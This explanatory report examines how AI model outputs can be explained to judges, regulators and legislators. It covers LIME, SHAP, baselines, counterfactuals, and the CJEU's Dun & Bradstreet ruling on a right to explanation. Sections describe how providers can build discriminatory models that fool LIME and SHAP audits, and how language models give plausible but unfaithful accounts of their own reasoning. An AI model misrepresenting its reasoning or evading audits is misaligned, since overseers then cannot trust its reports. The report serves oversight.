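# Explaining AI model behaviour to judges, regulators and legislators

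## What judges, regulators and legislators need an explanation for

Courts, public authorities and parliaments make binding decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually without being able to inspect them as an engineer would. A judge may find a computer-generated risk score in a defendant's file at sentencing. A regulator may have to approve a diagnostic tool, or fine the company that sells it. In this report, an *overseer* is a judge, juror, regulator or legislator who must decide something about an AI system without being an engineer. The field that tries to explain what such systems do is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) notes that much of the field's work serves developers who want to improve their own models. An explanation that helps a developer find a fault may be useless to an overseer deciding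 a case.

The legal debate over explaining AI took shape between 2017 and 2019, soon after the European Union had argued over whether its data-protection law, the GDPR, should give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, examined what explanations the law already demands of human decision-makers. It concluded that the law mostly requires an account of whether and how certain inputs affected an outcome, and that engineers can generally get this information from an AI system. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, doubted that this was enough. Readers of a description of a model's rules must still decide by intuition whether the rules are any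 good, and people value machine learning largely because it finds patterns that intuition misses. Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the debate had focused on explanations for defendants, doctors and military commanders and overlooked judges, who can insist on explanations case by case and so influence what developers build.

### Three kinds of decision

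A judge typically has one person's case to settle. Some US state courts use algorithmic risk assessments in bail, parole and sentencing. A judge who relies on one in sentencing has to give reasons for the sentence, may be reversed on appeal, and owes the defendant due process. Deeks counts all three as grounds for demanding an explanation. The judge needs to know why the tool gave this defendant this score. If the score is high because someone entered another man's conviction in the defendant's record, an account of what drove the score could reveal the mistake. The tool's average accuracy would not reveal it, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues make the general point that figures on overall performance cannot settle blame or innocence in a particular decision.

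A regulator has to look across many cases. British police use retrospective facial recognition, software that compares a picture of an unknown person with stored images such as custody photographs. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence in itself (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, relaying a Guardian story). Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already pressed forces that August to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026). For a regulator like the ICO, the useful facts are how often the system makes mistakes and which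 groups they affect. Even a perfect explanation of one false match would reveal neither, because a single error looks much the same whether it is rare or one of many affecting the same group.

Legislators write rules for systems they have never seen, including some that nobody has built yet. On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced new laws on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog to oversee the use of "current and future technologies" (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Its consultation response, published the same day, extends the plan to "similar technologies" (*New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, 2026). A member of parliament needs to know what the whole class of systems can do, how it tends to fail and what a given safeguard would cost to vote sensibly on such a framework,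 much more than why one vendor's software made a particular match.

The kind of fact an official needs depends only loosely on the office, though. A judge deciding whether a court may consider a piece of evidence needs error rates, much as a regulator does. A regulator investigating a complaint needs the reason for one output. Sometimes the decision requires no reason at all. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of US product liability, where someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer chose the design. Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, starts with whether the model is doing the job it was designed for and whether the person finding the facts understands its limits, including bias. According to the guide, judges need not be programmers,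 but "they need to know good questions to ask."

### What a trained model is

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer supplies a large set of past examples and a procedure that searches them for patterns and sets the rules. The result is a trained model, in effect a formula that turns inputs into an output using numbers that no person chose. Baker and Hobart caution judges that this "learning" is statistical and differs from human learning.

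A toy model makes this concrete. Imagine a lender with records of past borrowers, some of whom repaid and some of whom did not. The lender runs a training procedure on the records and gets this:

Credit score = 500 + 2 × (income in thousands) − 40 × (missed payments) + 10 × (years at current address)

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand, two missed payments and one year at the address scores 500 + 80 − 80 + 10 = 510, so the lender refuses the loan. This is a *glass-box model*, one simple enough for a person to read and recompute in full by hand.

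Even so, the numbers in the formula do not read as reasons. One missed payment cancels out 20 thousand of income, and four more years at the same address make up for one missed payment. Nobody at the lender decided on either trade-off, and the only basis for the 40 is that it fitted the records. A loan officer who used such a rule could at least try to defend it by explaining what missed payments reveal about a borrower.

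Most models in serious use are also far harder to understand. Selbst and Barocas name four properties that keep a model understandable to people, and the toy score has all of them. It is linear, because each extra thousand of income adds two points whatever the starting level. It is monotonic, because more income never lowers the score. It is continuous, because a small change in income never makes the score jump (though the approval decision does jump, at 600). And it has few dimensions, with only three inputs. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of connected nodes and adjusts the weight of each connection during training. Of the four properties, it generally has only continuity. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when it is so complex that a person can't work out in their head what it would do with a given input.

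People call a model a "black box" whether it is secret or too hard to understand, but the two problems need different remedies. If the lender kept the toy formula as a trade secret, a court could solve the problem by ordering the lender to disclose it. The same order to the owner of a large neural network would produce a file of numbers that the judge could not use, and even the owner's engineers might not find the answer in it.

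### One output, a whole model, and the choices of its makers

A *local* explanation accounts for one output, while a *global* explanation describes how the model behaves over the whole range of inputs. With the toy model, the formula is the global explanation and the sum that comes to 510 is the local one, so the step from global to local is trivial. With a complex model, a local explanation may hold for one person only. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that payment history may account for one applicant's refusal and low income for the next. An overseer learns little about the model in general from either fact. To explain an inscrutable model in either way, engineers usually apply a separate method once the model is finished, which produces a *post-hoc explanation*.

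The third thing to explain is what people did. Someone at the lender chose the records, decided that years at an address should count, and set the line at 600, but the formula does not record their reasons. Selbst and Barocas give examples of such choices in credit scoring. A lender that wants to avoid defaults trains a model to predict default, while one that wants profit may train it to predict profit per applicant, and the two models will favour different people. One lender might automatically reject everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50 per cent. A credit union with the same model might send everyone between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer.

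In Chicago, a police model produced a list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime within a year. The city sought money for the scheme by promising these people extra social services, but in the end only put them under surveillance. A complete and correct explanation of why each person was on the list could miss this problem, because it lay in how the city used the list.

The ICO's official guidance, *What goes into an explanation?*, also draws this distinction. It separates outcome-based explanations, about the result of one decision, from process-based ones, about how an organisation designed and ran its system. It lists six types of explanation, and only the "rationale" type concerns the logic that led to the result. The others cover who is responsible, which data the organisation used, fairness, safety and performance, and wider impact. Including these is sensible,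 but an organisation can produce extensive documentation as an explanation without saying why it refused a particular applicant.

### Explanation and justification

Explaining an output means describing how it came about, while justifying it means showing that it was right or, in a court's terms, lawful. McDermid and colleagues stress that technical methods can only explain. These methods can show that a model gave a feature a large weight, but the people who trained the model have to supply a good reason for that weight. Lawyers want explanations chiefly to help establish whether an output was justified. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on the subject treats explanation as a way for interested parties to assess whether an automated decision is justified.

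Some questions need less explanation than others. To find out whether race played a part in a refused loan, Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose giving the system the same application with only the race changed and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the court has what it needs and doesn't have to examine the system's inner workings, including any trade secrets. But the toy model would pass this test because race is not among its inputs. It might still disadvantage one racial group through years at address, if that group moves house more often than another in the lender's area. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a model can reconstruct a protected characteristic from other inputs even when it is left out of the data, so a lender has to collect the characteristic in order to test for such stand-ins. The refused applicant could therefore have a complete and true explanation of the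 510 and be no closer to knowing whether the refusal was lawful.

Selbst and Barocas argue that people who read an explanation of a model's rules normally judge by intuition whether those rules are acceptable, often without noticing that they are doing so. In one of their examples, a model that predicted complications from pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors could see that something was off, and they found that asthma patients had done better in the records because they watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got quicker treatment. The pattern in the data was real, but treating asthma patients as low-risk because of it would have been dangerous. Intuition worked here because everyone knows that asthma affects breathing. Selbst and Barocas contrast this with a hypothetical model that linked survival to skin cancer. A doctor would have found that link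 strange but could not have rejected it for that reason alone, since strange findings are sometimes correct.

People also accept explanations too easily when they fit intuition. In a well-known experiment, researchers examined an image model that told wolves from huskies and found that it relied mainly on snow in the background. This makes immediate sense, because wolves are thought to live where there is snow. Selbst and Barocas would have found it equally convincing if the huskies had been the ones in the snow. They admit that while drafting their article they disagreed about which animal it was and had to look it up.

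They still value overseers' common sense, which catches plain errors quickly and brings in knowledge that the training data lack. For the strange cases, they want developers to document their choices and open the record to scrutiny. Their disagreement with the Harvard group is narrower than it looks. If a statute forbids the use of one factor, a judge who learns that the factor changed the result has nearly everything needed to decide, but a regulator who must judge whether a model's rules are reasonable still has most of the work to do after learning what the rules are.

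### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of this assumes that the explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often treated as one. A *faithful* explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output, while a *plausible* one convinces the people who read it. Suppose the lender's letter to the refused applicant gives an unstable work history as the reason. This is plausible but false, because the formula has no input for work history. The applicant could catch the error in a minute if the model were a glass box, but nobody could check the same letter by eye if the model were inscrutable.

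Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it convinces the judge but misrepresents that reasoning, they write that this "may be the worst-case scenario", which implies that it is worse than an explanation that fails to convince. Asking the judge whether the explanation seems accurate does not help, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

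Better decisions do not prove that an explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although every highlight is fabricated. The system helps users who only have to accept or reject answers, but a judge who copied its highlights into a written judgment would be giving false reasons.

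Engineers can partly test whether an explanation is faithful to the system it describes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest treating the explanation as a small model, changing the inputs slightly, and counting how often its predictions match the system's. A regulator could then require a minimum rate of agreement. Matching outputs are still only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will prove strictly faithful everywhere, and suggest asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task and kind of input.

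Language models, the systems behind chatbots, widen the gap because they explain themselves on request. Training on human writing pushes them towards answers that sound human, so their self-explanations are plausible by default, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues. Measuring how faithful these explanations are remains an unsolved problem. The available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

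Legislators have the most to lose by overlooking faithfulness, because a duty to "explain" that does not mention it can be met with an explanation that is plausible but wrong about how the model works. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call explainable AI "fool's gold" for lawmakers who want transparency. They would prefer lawmakers to consider models that people can interpret directly, and to acknowledge openly that such models are sometimes less accurate.

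## Scores showing which inputs mattered

*Feature attribution*, a common kind of post-hoc explanation, scores each input by how far it moved the output relative to a comparison case, called the *baseline*. A refused borrower might read that missed payments lowered their credit score by 60 points and a low income lowered it by 20. Because these figures look exact, overseers can easily forget that they depend on somebody's choice of method and baseline. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

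### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which is designed to work on any model because it only has to feed in inputs and record the outputs. To explain one loan decision, LIME makes several thousand altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simpler model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to match those outputs as closely as possible, giving more importance to copies that closely resemble the original application. LIME gives the weights in that sum as its explanation of the decision.

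LIME looks for the simple model g that makes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) as small as possible. L measures how badly g mismatches the black-box model f, with π giving near copies more influence than distant ones. Ω penalises complexity, which keeps the explanation short. For the toy lender's formula, LIME would return roughly the original weights of 2, −40 and 10, because the formula is already a weighted sum.

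The method can expose faults. In one test, a text classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It got 94 per cent of the messages held back from training right, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have trusted it. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group.

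Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no weighted sum that describes a model's behaviour faithfully if the effects of its inputs vary sharply even among cases close to the one in question. They suggested measuring the mismatch between the weighted sum and the model, and showing it to the user.

### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline as the payoff.

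The calculation starts from the baseline profile and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how far the output moves at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order of switching and averages the results. The formula is:

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the score of input i, and n is the number of inputs.
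- S is any group of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is how many inputs it contains.
- v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the rest have baseline values. If the baseline is a set of people, v(S) is an average over them.
- The second bracket is therefore what input i adds when it joins S.
- An exclamation mark means multiplying down to one, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs there are six orders, and i comes first in two of them, so the empty group has a weight of 2/6.

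The order makes no difference in the toy formula, because each input adds or subtracts the same points whatever the others are, but it does matter in most complex models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Whichever comes second gets the whole 4, so each gets 2 after averaging. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, so a refusal notice with room for two reasons would list those. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would take 4 off the risk score. If the lender's records overstated this applicant's use of credit, the notice would give no reason to check them.

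Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties: they sum exactly to the gap, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof gives SHAP some authority, but it applies only once someone decides what "absent" means. A lender's model can't run with the income left blank, so the software fills in a value from the baseline.

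### How the baseline changes the main reason

For a weighted sum like the toy formula, an input's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. The table compares the refused applicant first with the average of all applicants, then with a typical applicant who only just qualified.

| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | SHAP score | Applicant who just qualified | SHAP score |
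|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −20 | 45 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −60 | 1 | −40 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −40 | 6 | −50 |
| Credit score | 510 | 630 | −120 in all | 610 | −100 in all |

Both sets of SHAP scores are correct, and each adds up to the exact gap. But the main reason for the refusal is missed payments in the first comparison and a short time at the address in the second, so a letter giving a single reason could truthfully give either. Years at address might also act as a stand-in for race, and a lender that preferred not to draw attention to it could choose the first baseline, which is defensible, and report missed payments. A letter giving two reasons would be safer here, because the same two inputs have the highest scores in both comparisons.

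US law allows both comparisons. Under Regulation B, lenders must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons", and the official commentary gives as examples comparing them with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline near the approval line, because the notice has to explain why this person fell short and help them to qualify. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a SHAP-type procedure for writing such notices. The procedure permits a baseline near the approval line, but their worked example compares the applicant with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input.

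Even applicants "near the approval line" can differ widely. An applicant with an income of 75 thousand, one missed payment and no time at the address would also score 610. Compared with that applicant, the refused applicant's income scores −70, missed payments −40 and address +10, so income becomes the main reason.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, or baseline. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), different baselines suit different questions, so this is not a defect in the mathematics. The mistake is to leave the baseline unstated or to present the scores as the only right ones. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does little to help a loan applicant who receives a single letter answering a question the lender chose.

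### Explanations from an opponent

The harm this freedom does depends on who has it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the reader have opposed interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the refusal. The bank also chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the reference data that supply the baseline.

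Bordt and colleagues showed that these choices can change the result. They ran four methods on one person's record and one income-prediction model. A version of SHAP gave the first of the 12 inputs a large score, while another method, DiCE, gave the ninth the most weight. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) made the same prediction 94 per cent of the time, yet their SHAP scores differed even for a patient they agreed on. In a constructed example with two groups of people (say, men and women applying for credit), switching the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost all of the score from one input to the other.

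A bank could try several versions and keep the most convenient without telling a lie. An examiner would struggle to object if the bank had used standard software with sensible settings. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the law's aims in adversarial contexts.

Practitioners run into the same ambiguity even without an opponent. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

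The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, and had only seven inputs per person. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of inputs tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which have 20 inputs, and seemed to grow with the model's complexity. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

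Some of these conflicts are harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME's −40 for each missed payment and SHAP's −60 for this applicant's missed payments are both true of the toy formula. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more often. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

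### Biased models with innocent explanations

Besides picking a convenient baseline, a determined provider can build a model that produces misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on US defendants, US communities and German borrowers to build models that decided real cases purely by race or purely by gender, but were designed to make the LIME and SHAP explanations look innocent. Both methods probe a model with artificial cases, so they can miss how it treats real people. Tabulating the decisions by race or gender would have revealed the bias, because the decisions depended on nothing else.

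Later work has confirmed the weakness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports proofs that a provider can disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. According to the survey, this limits what such methods can guarantee, but they still have some use in audits.

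Other ways of hiding discrimination would be much harder to call fraud. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that routine-looking data preparation, such as sorting ages into bands, changes SHAP scores, and that a provider could exploit this. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) raises the cruder possibility that a lender automatically discards any explanation that reveals the use of a forbidden input.

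### What a correct score does not predict

Even a correct SHAP score can mislead a reader who takes it as advice. Suppose the lender replaces the straight line for income in the toy formula with a curve. An income of 40 thousand still gets 80 points and an income of 50 thousand still gets 100, but 45 thousand gets only 70. For an applicant earning 40 thousand, the SHAP score for income is still −20 relative to the average applicant. If that applicant concluded that a slightly higher income would help and reapplied earning 45 thousand, they would lose 10 points.

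In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem extends to every method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. Complete means that the scores sum to the difference between the output and the baseline's average output. Linear means that when a model just adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect.

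If the model comes from a family broad enough to include ordinary neural networks, then any score it receives is shared by models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant. A reader might use the score alone to judge whether the model responds to small changes in an input. The theorem shows that the guaranteed rate at which the reader correctly identifies models that respond, plus the guaranteed rate for models that don't, cannot exceed 1, a total the reader could also reach by tossing a coin.

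This is a worst-case result, so the scores could be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method was about as good as guessing.

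The theorem does not apply to linear models such as the original toy formula, where the scores point in the right direction. It also does not show that SHAP divides the gap wrongly. A lender with a complex model could still truthfully write that, compared with the average applicant, missed payments account for 60 of the missing 120 points, but could not infer from those scores what the applicant should change.

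To test whether a model relies on a particular part of its input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it repeatedly with the input changed. Their example is an X-ray model that might be relying on a ten-pixel watermark. If there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes, about 20,000 runs would detect this reliance more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

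Inputs that carry much the same information cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (placing every input above or below every other). In the paper's lending example, a developer retrains the same credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. SHAP can put income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. The paper reports this kind of instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

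Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models brings the rate of such reversals below 1 per cent, but some inputs are then reported as tied. However, the average describes a family of models, only one of which refused the applicant, and the original ranking was right for that model. Retraining would show that the lender's stated reason depended partly on chance, which a regulator may well want to know.

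### The defence of post-hoc explanation

Supporters of these methods reply that every explanation leaves things out. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) compares the methods with scientific models. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, yet it explains how gases behave in many situations. Similarly, a driver can truthfully say that the engine died because he forgot the clutch, without mentioning combustion. On this view, a simplification is sound when what it omits does not affect the result, so it hardly matters that a short list of inputs skips millions of connections inside the model if the list correctly identifies what the applicant would have to change.

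The gas law is not completely faithful to how gases behave, but people still use it, and a simple stand-in for an AI model can likewise be useful without matching the model completely. This answers a prominent objection. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, argues that if a simple stand-in matched a black-box model completely, the model would no longer be a black box, so any useful stand-in must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The paper favours having experts verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead.

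It is harder to answer the charge that the faithfulness of these explanations is unknown. Engineers know from long testing when the gas law fails, but Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to tell in advance whether an attribution method would work for a given task without strong additional knowledge of the model and the data. The Cardiff article accepts this concern but treats it as a difficult, ordinary research problem. Its comparisons also come from settings where everybody wants the right answer, such as an engineer calculating a load so that a bridge will stand. A developer using LIME to find out what is wrong with a text classifier similarly wants the right answer, and Bordt and colleagues accept post-hoc explanation for such purposes. A bank defending a refusal is in a different position because it wants to justify its decision.

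### What an authority could demand

An authority that has to work with attributions can still take away much of the explainer's freedom by requiring the provider to fix the method, settings and baseline in writing before any decision is in dispute, and to apply them to everyone. The baseline must be worded exactly, as in "the average of everyone who scored between 600 and 620 last year". "Applicants near the approval line" is too vague because many different profiles would fit it. The provider should also state how the software fills in absent inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a theorem that two standard versions of the Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor when inputs are perfectly correlated.

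The second demand is for stability checks. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces the variation in SHAP scores to the random sampling of input groups, the choice of background data and the training of the model. A provider can repeat the analysis while varying each of these, and report how often the main reason changes. In the toy case, if the applicant who just qualified had spent five years at the address instead of six, address and missed payments would tie at −40. A refusal letter would then pass the check if it named both reasons, but not if it named only the address.

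To rerun the analysis, an authority also needs the reference data, the settings and the ability to put its own inputs through the model. Bordt and colleagues warn that even with full access to code and data, an examiner cannot prove that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another. In their view, an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for a discrimination audit, but it goes too far for a single refusal, because the applicant may have a legal right to reasons even when the regulator can test the decision itself. The regulator could use the same access to test those reasons. In the toy case, it would find that removing both missed payments, the main reason under the first baseline, raises the applicant's score only to 590, which is still a refusal.

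## Reasons for a single decision, and what would have changed it

With no missed payments and one more year at the address, the refused applicant would have scored 600 and got the loan. This statement is a *counterfactual explanation*, meaning that it describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought the idea into explainable AI in 2017, in a paper on automated decisions and the GDPR. Counterfactual explanations appeal to lawyers because they give applicants definite information about their own case, and the lender can produce them without describing the model.

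### The nearest approved applicant

The method searches for an imaginary applicant whom the model would have approved and who differs as little as possible from the real one. If x stands for the real applicant's inputs, x′ for the imaginary applicant's and f for the model, the task is to

find the x′ that makes d(x, x′) as small as possible, provided that f(x′) ≥ 600.

Here d measures distance by combining changes in income, missed payments and years at the address into one figure. Somebody has to choose how to combine them, because there is no natural way to equate a thousand of income with a year in the same house. A common choice is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then add up the results.

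The toy applicant was 90 points short. The table shows three ways to make up the gap and the distance of each under two versions of this rule. In both versions, income typically varies by 20 thousand and time at the address by 5 years. Missed payments vary by 1.5 among all applicants, but only by 0.5 among approved applicants, who rarely miss any.

| Change that would have led to approval | Distance, using all applicants | Distance, using approved applicants |
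|---|---|---|
| Income of 85 thousand instead of 40 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Ten years at the address instead of one | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| No missed payments, and two years at the address | 1.53 | 4.20 |

The third change is the smallest under the first version, and the second change is the smallest under the second version. If the lender used the second version but ruled out advice about where to live, the smallest change would be the first, an income of 85 thousand. The lender could therefore defend a rule that makes any of the three the "smallest change", much as the choice of baseline decided the main reason in a feature attribution.

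The three changes are useful for different things. Few people can more than double their income, and waiting nine years is not practical advice. Nobody can undo a missed payment, but an applicant who learns that missed payments mattered might check the file and find that one of them was somebody else's. The distance measure doesn't reflect these differences. A lender could list all three changes, which would leave it less room to choose which ones the applicant sees.

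Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, which is an advantage over attribution scores. A regulator enters an income of 85 thousand instead of 40 thousand and sees whether the refusal turns into an approval. The check covers only the version of the model that was tested. A counterfactual is not a promise of a loan, and it may no longer hold if the lender retrains the model before the applicant comes back with a higher income.

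A correct counterfactual can also leave the legal question unanswered. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger, which is evidence of age discrimination. Because nobody can become younger, a method designed to give practical advice might instead tell the applicant to cancel some credit cards. That answer may well be true, but it leaves out the fact about age that a court would want. In the toy case, an applicant who is told only about income never learns that the lender also counts years at the address. An applicant who is told about the address still cannot tell from this whether it works as a stand-in for race.

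*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) cites research in which judges did not find traditional counterfactual explanations intuitive and got limited help from them in understanding a legal case.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires them or the person has consented, but the person can then ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because that word appears only in the regulation's preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument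 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had told CK little about how it reached her score, except that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough. The company told her nothing further, but the city of Vienna refused her request to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again.

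The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out exactly what the company should hand over. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

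The information the company sent CK showed that she had very good credit, but the profile actually used had led to her refusal over a €10 bill. The Vienna court worried that, without a check, companies could supply false information unnoticed and the right to information would be useless.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It based this on the right to contest a decision, which a person cannot properly exercise without understanding why the decision went against her. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and in a form that is easy to understand, even if the system is complicated. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), has no legal force but describes the duty slightly more fully than the corresponding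 paragraph of the judgment. It says the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. That seems right for a person in CK's position, although the one-line toy formula might pass with a sentence or two of explanation. But the expert had asked for the formula mainly so that somebody could verify the company's account, and a formula is much better for that purpose than a simple summary. The Court was deciding what would let CK understand the decision, so a judge who suspects that the summary is false still needs the expert's list.

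The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough if the company told CK how far different data about her would have changed the outcome. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, and it gives the method a standing in EU law that attribution scores do not have. But the Court left the decision to the Vienna court and did not say which variation the company should report or who chooses it. A lender in the toy case could report the income of 85 thousand and not mention the address.

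The words "actually applied" may matter more. They legally require a faithful explanation, and the Court decided CK's case on that basis. If the company had withheld the profile that the phone operator used, CK could get it through her ordinary right of access to her data. The company would also have to explain how it reached the real result and why that result differed from the flattering one it had sent her.

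### Who looks behind the trade secret

Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow a country to settle the question in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand the disputed material to the data-protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and may pass on all, part or none of the material. Under the GDPR's preamble, this balancing should not leave the person with no information at all.

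The expert's list of other people's scores would have to follow this route, so CK does not automatically receive the means to verify the explanation, but an official can demand them. This division of labour is sensible if the official has somebody to do the calculations.

The Court does not decide the underlying dispute in such cases. It answered the questions and sent the case back to Vienna.

### SCHUFA and the companies that only supply a score

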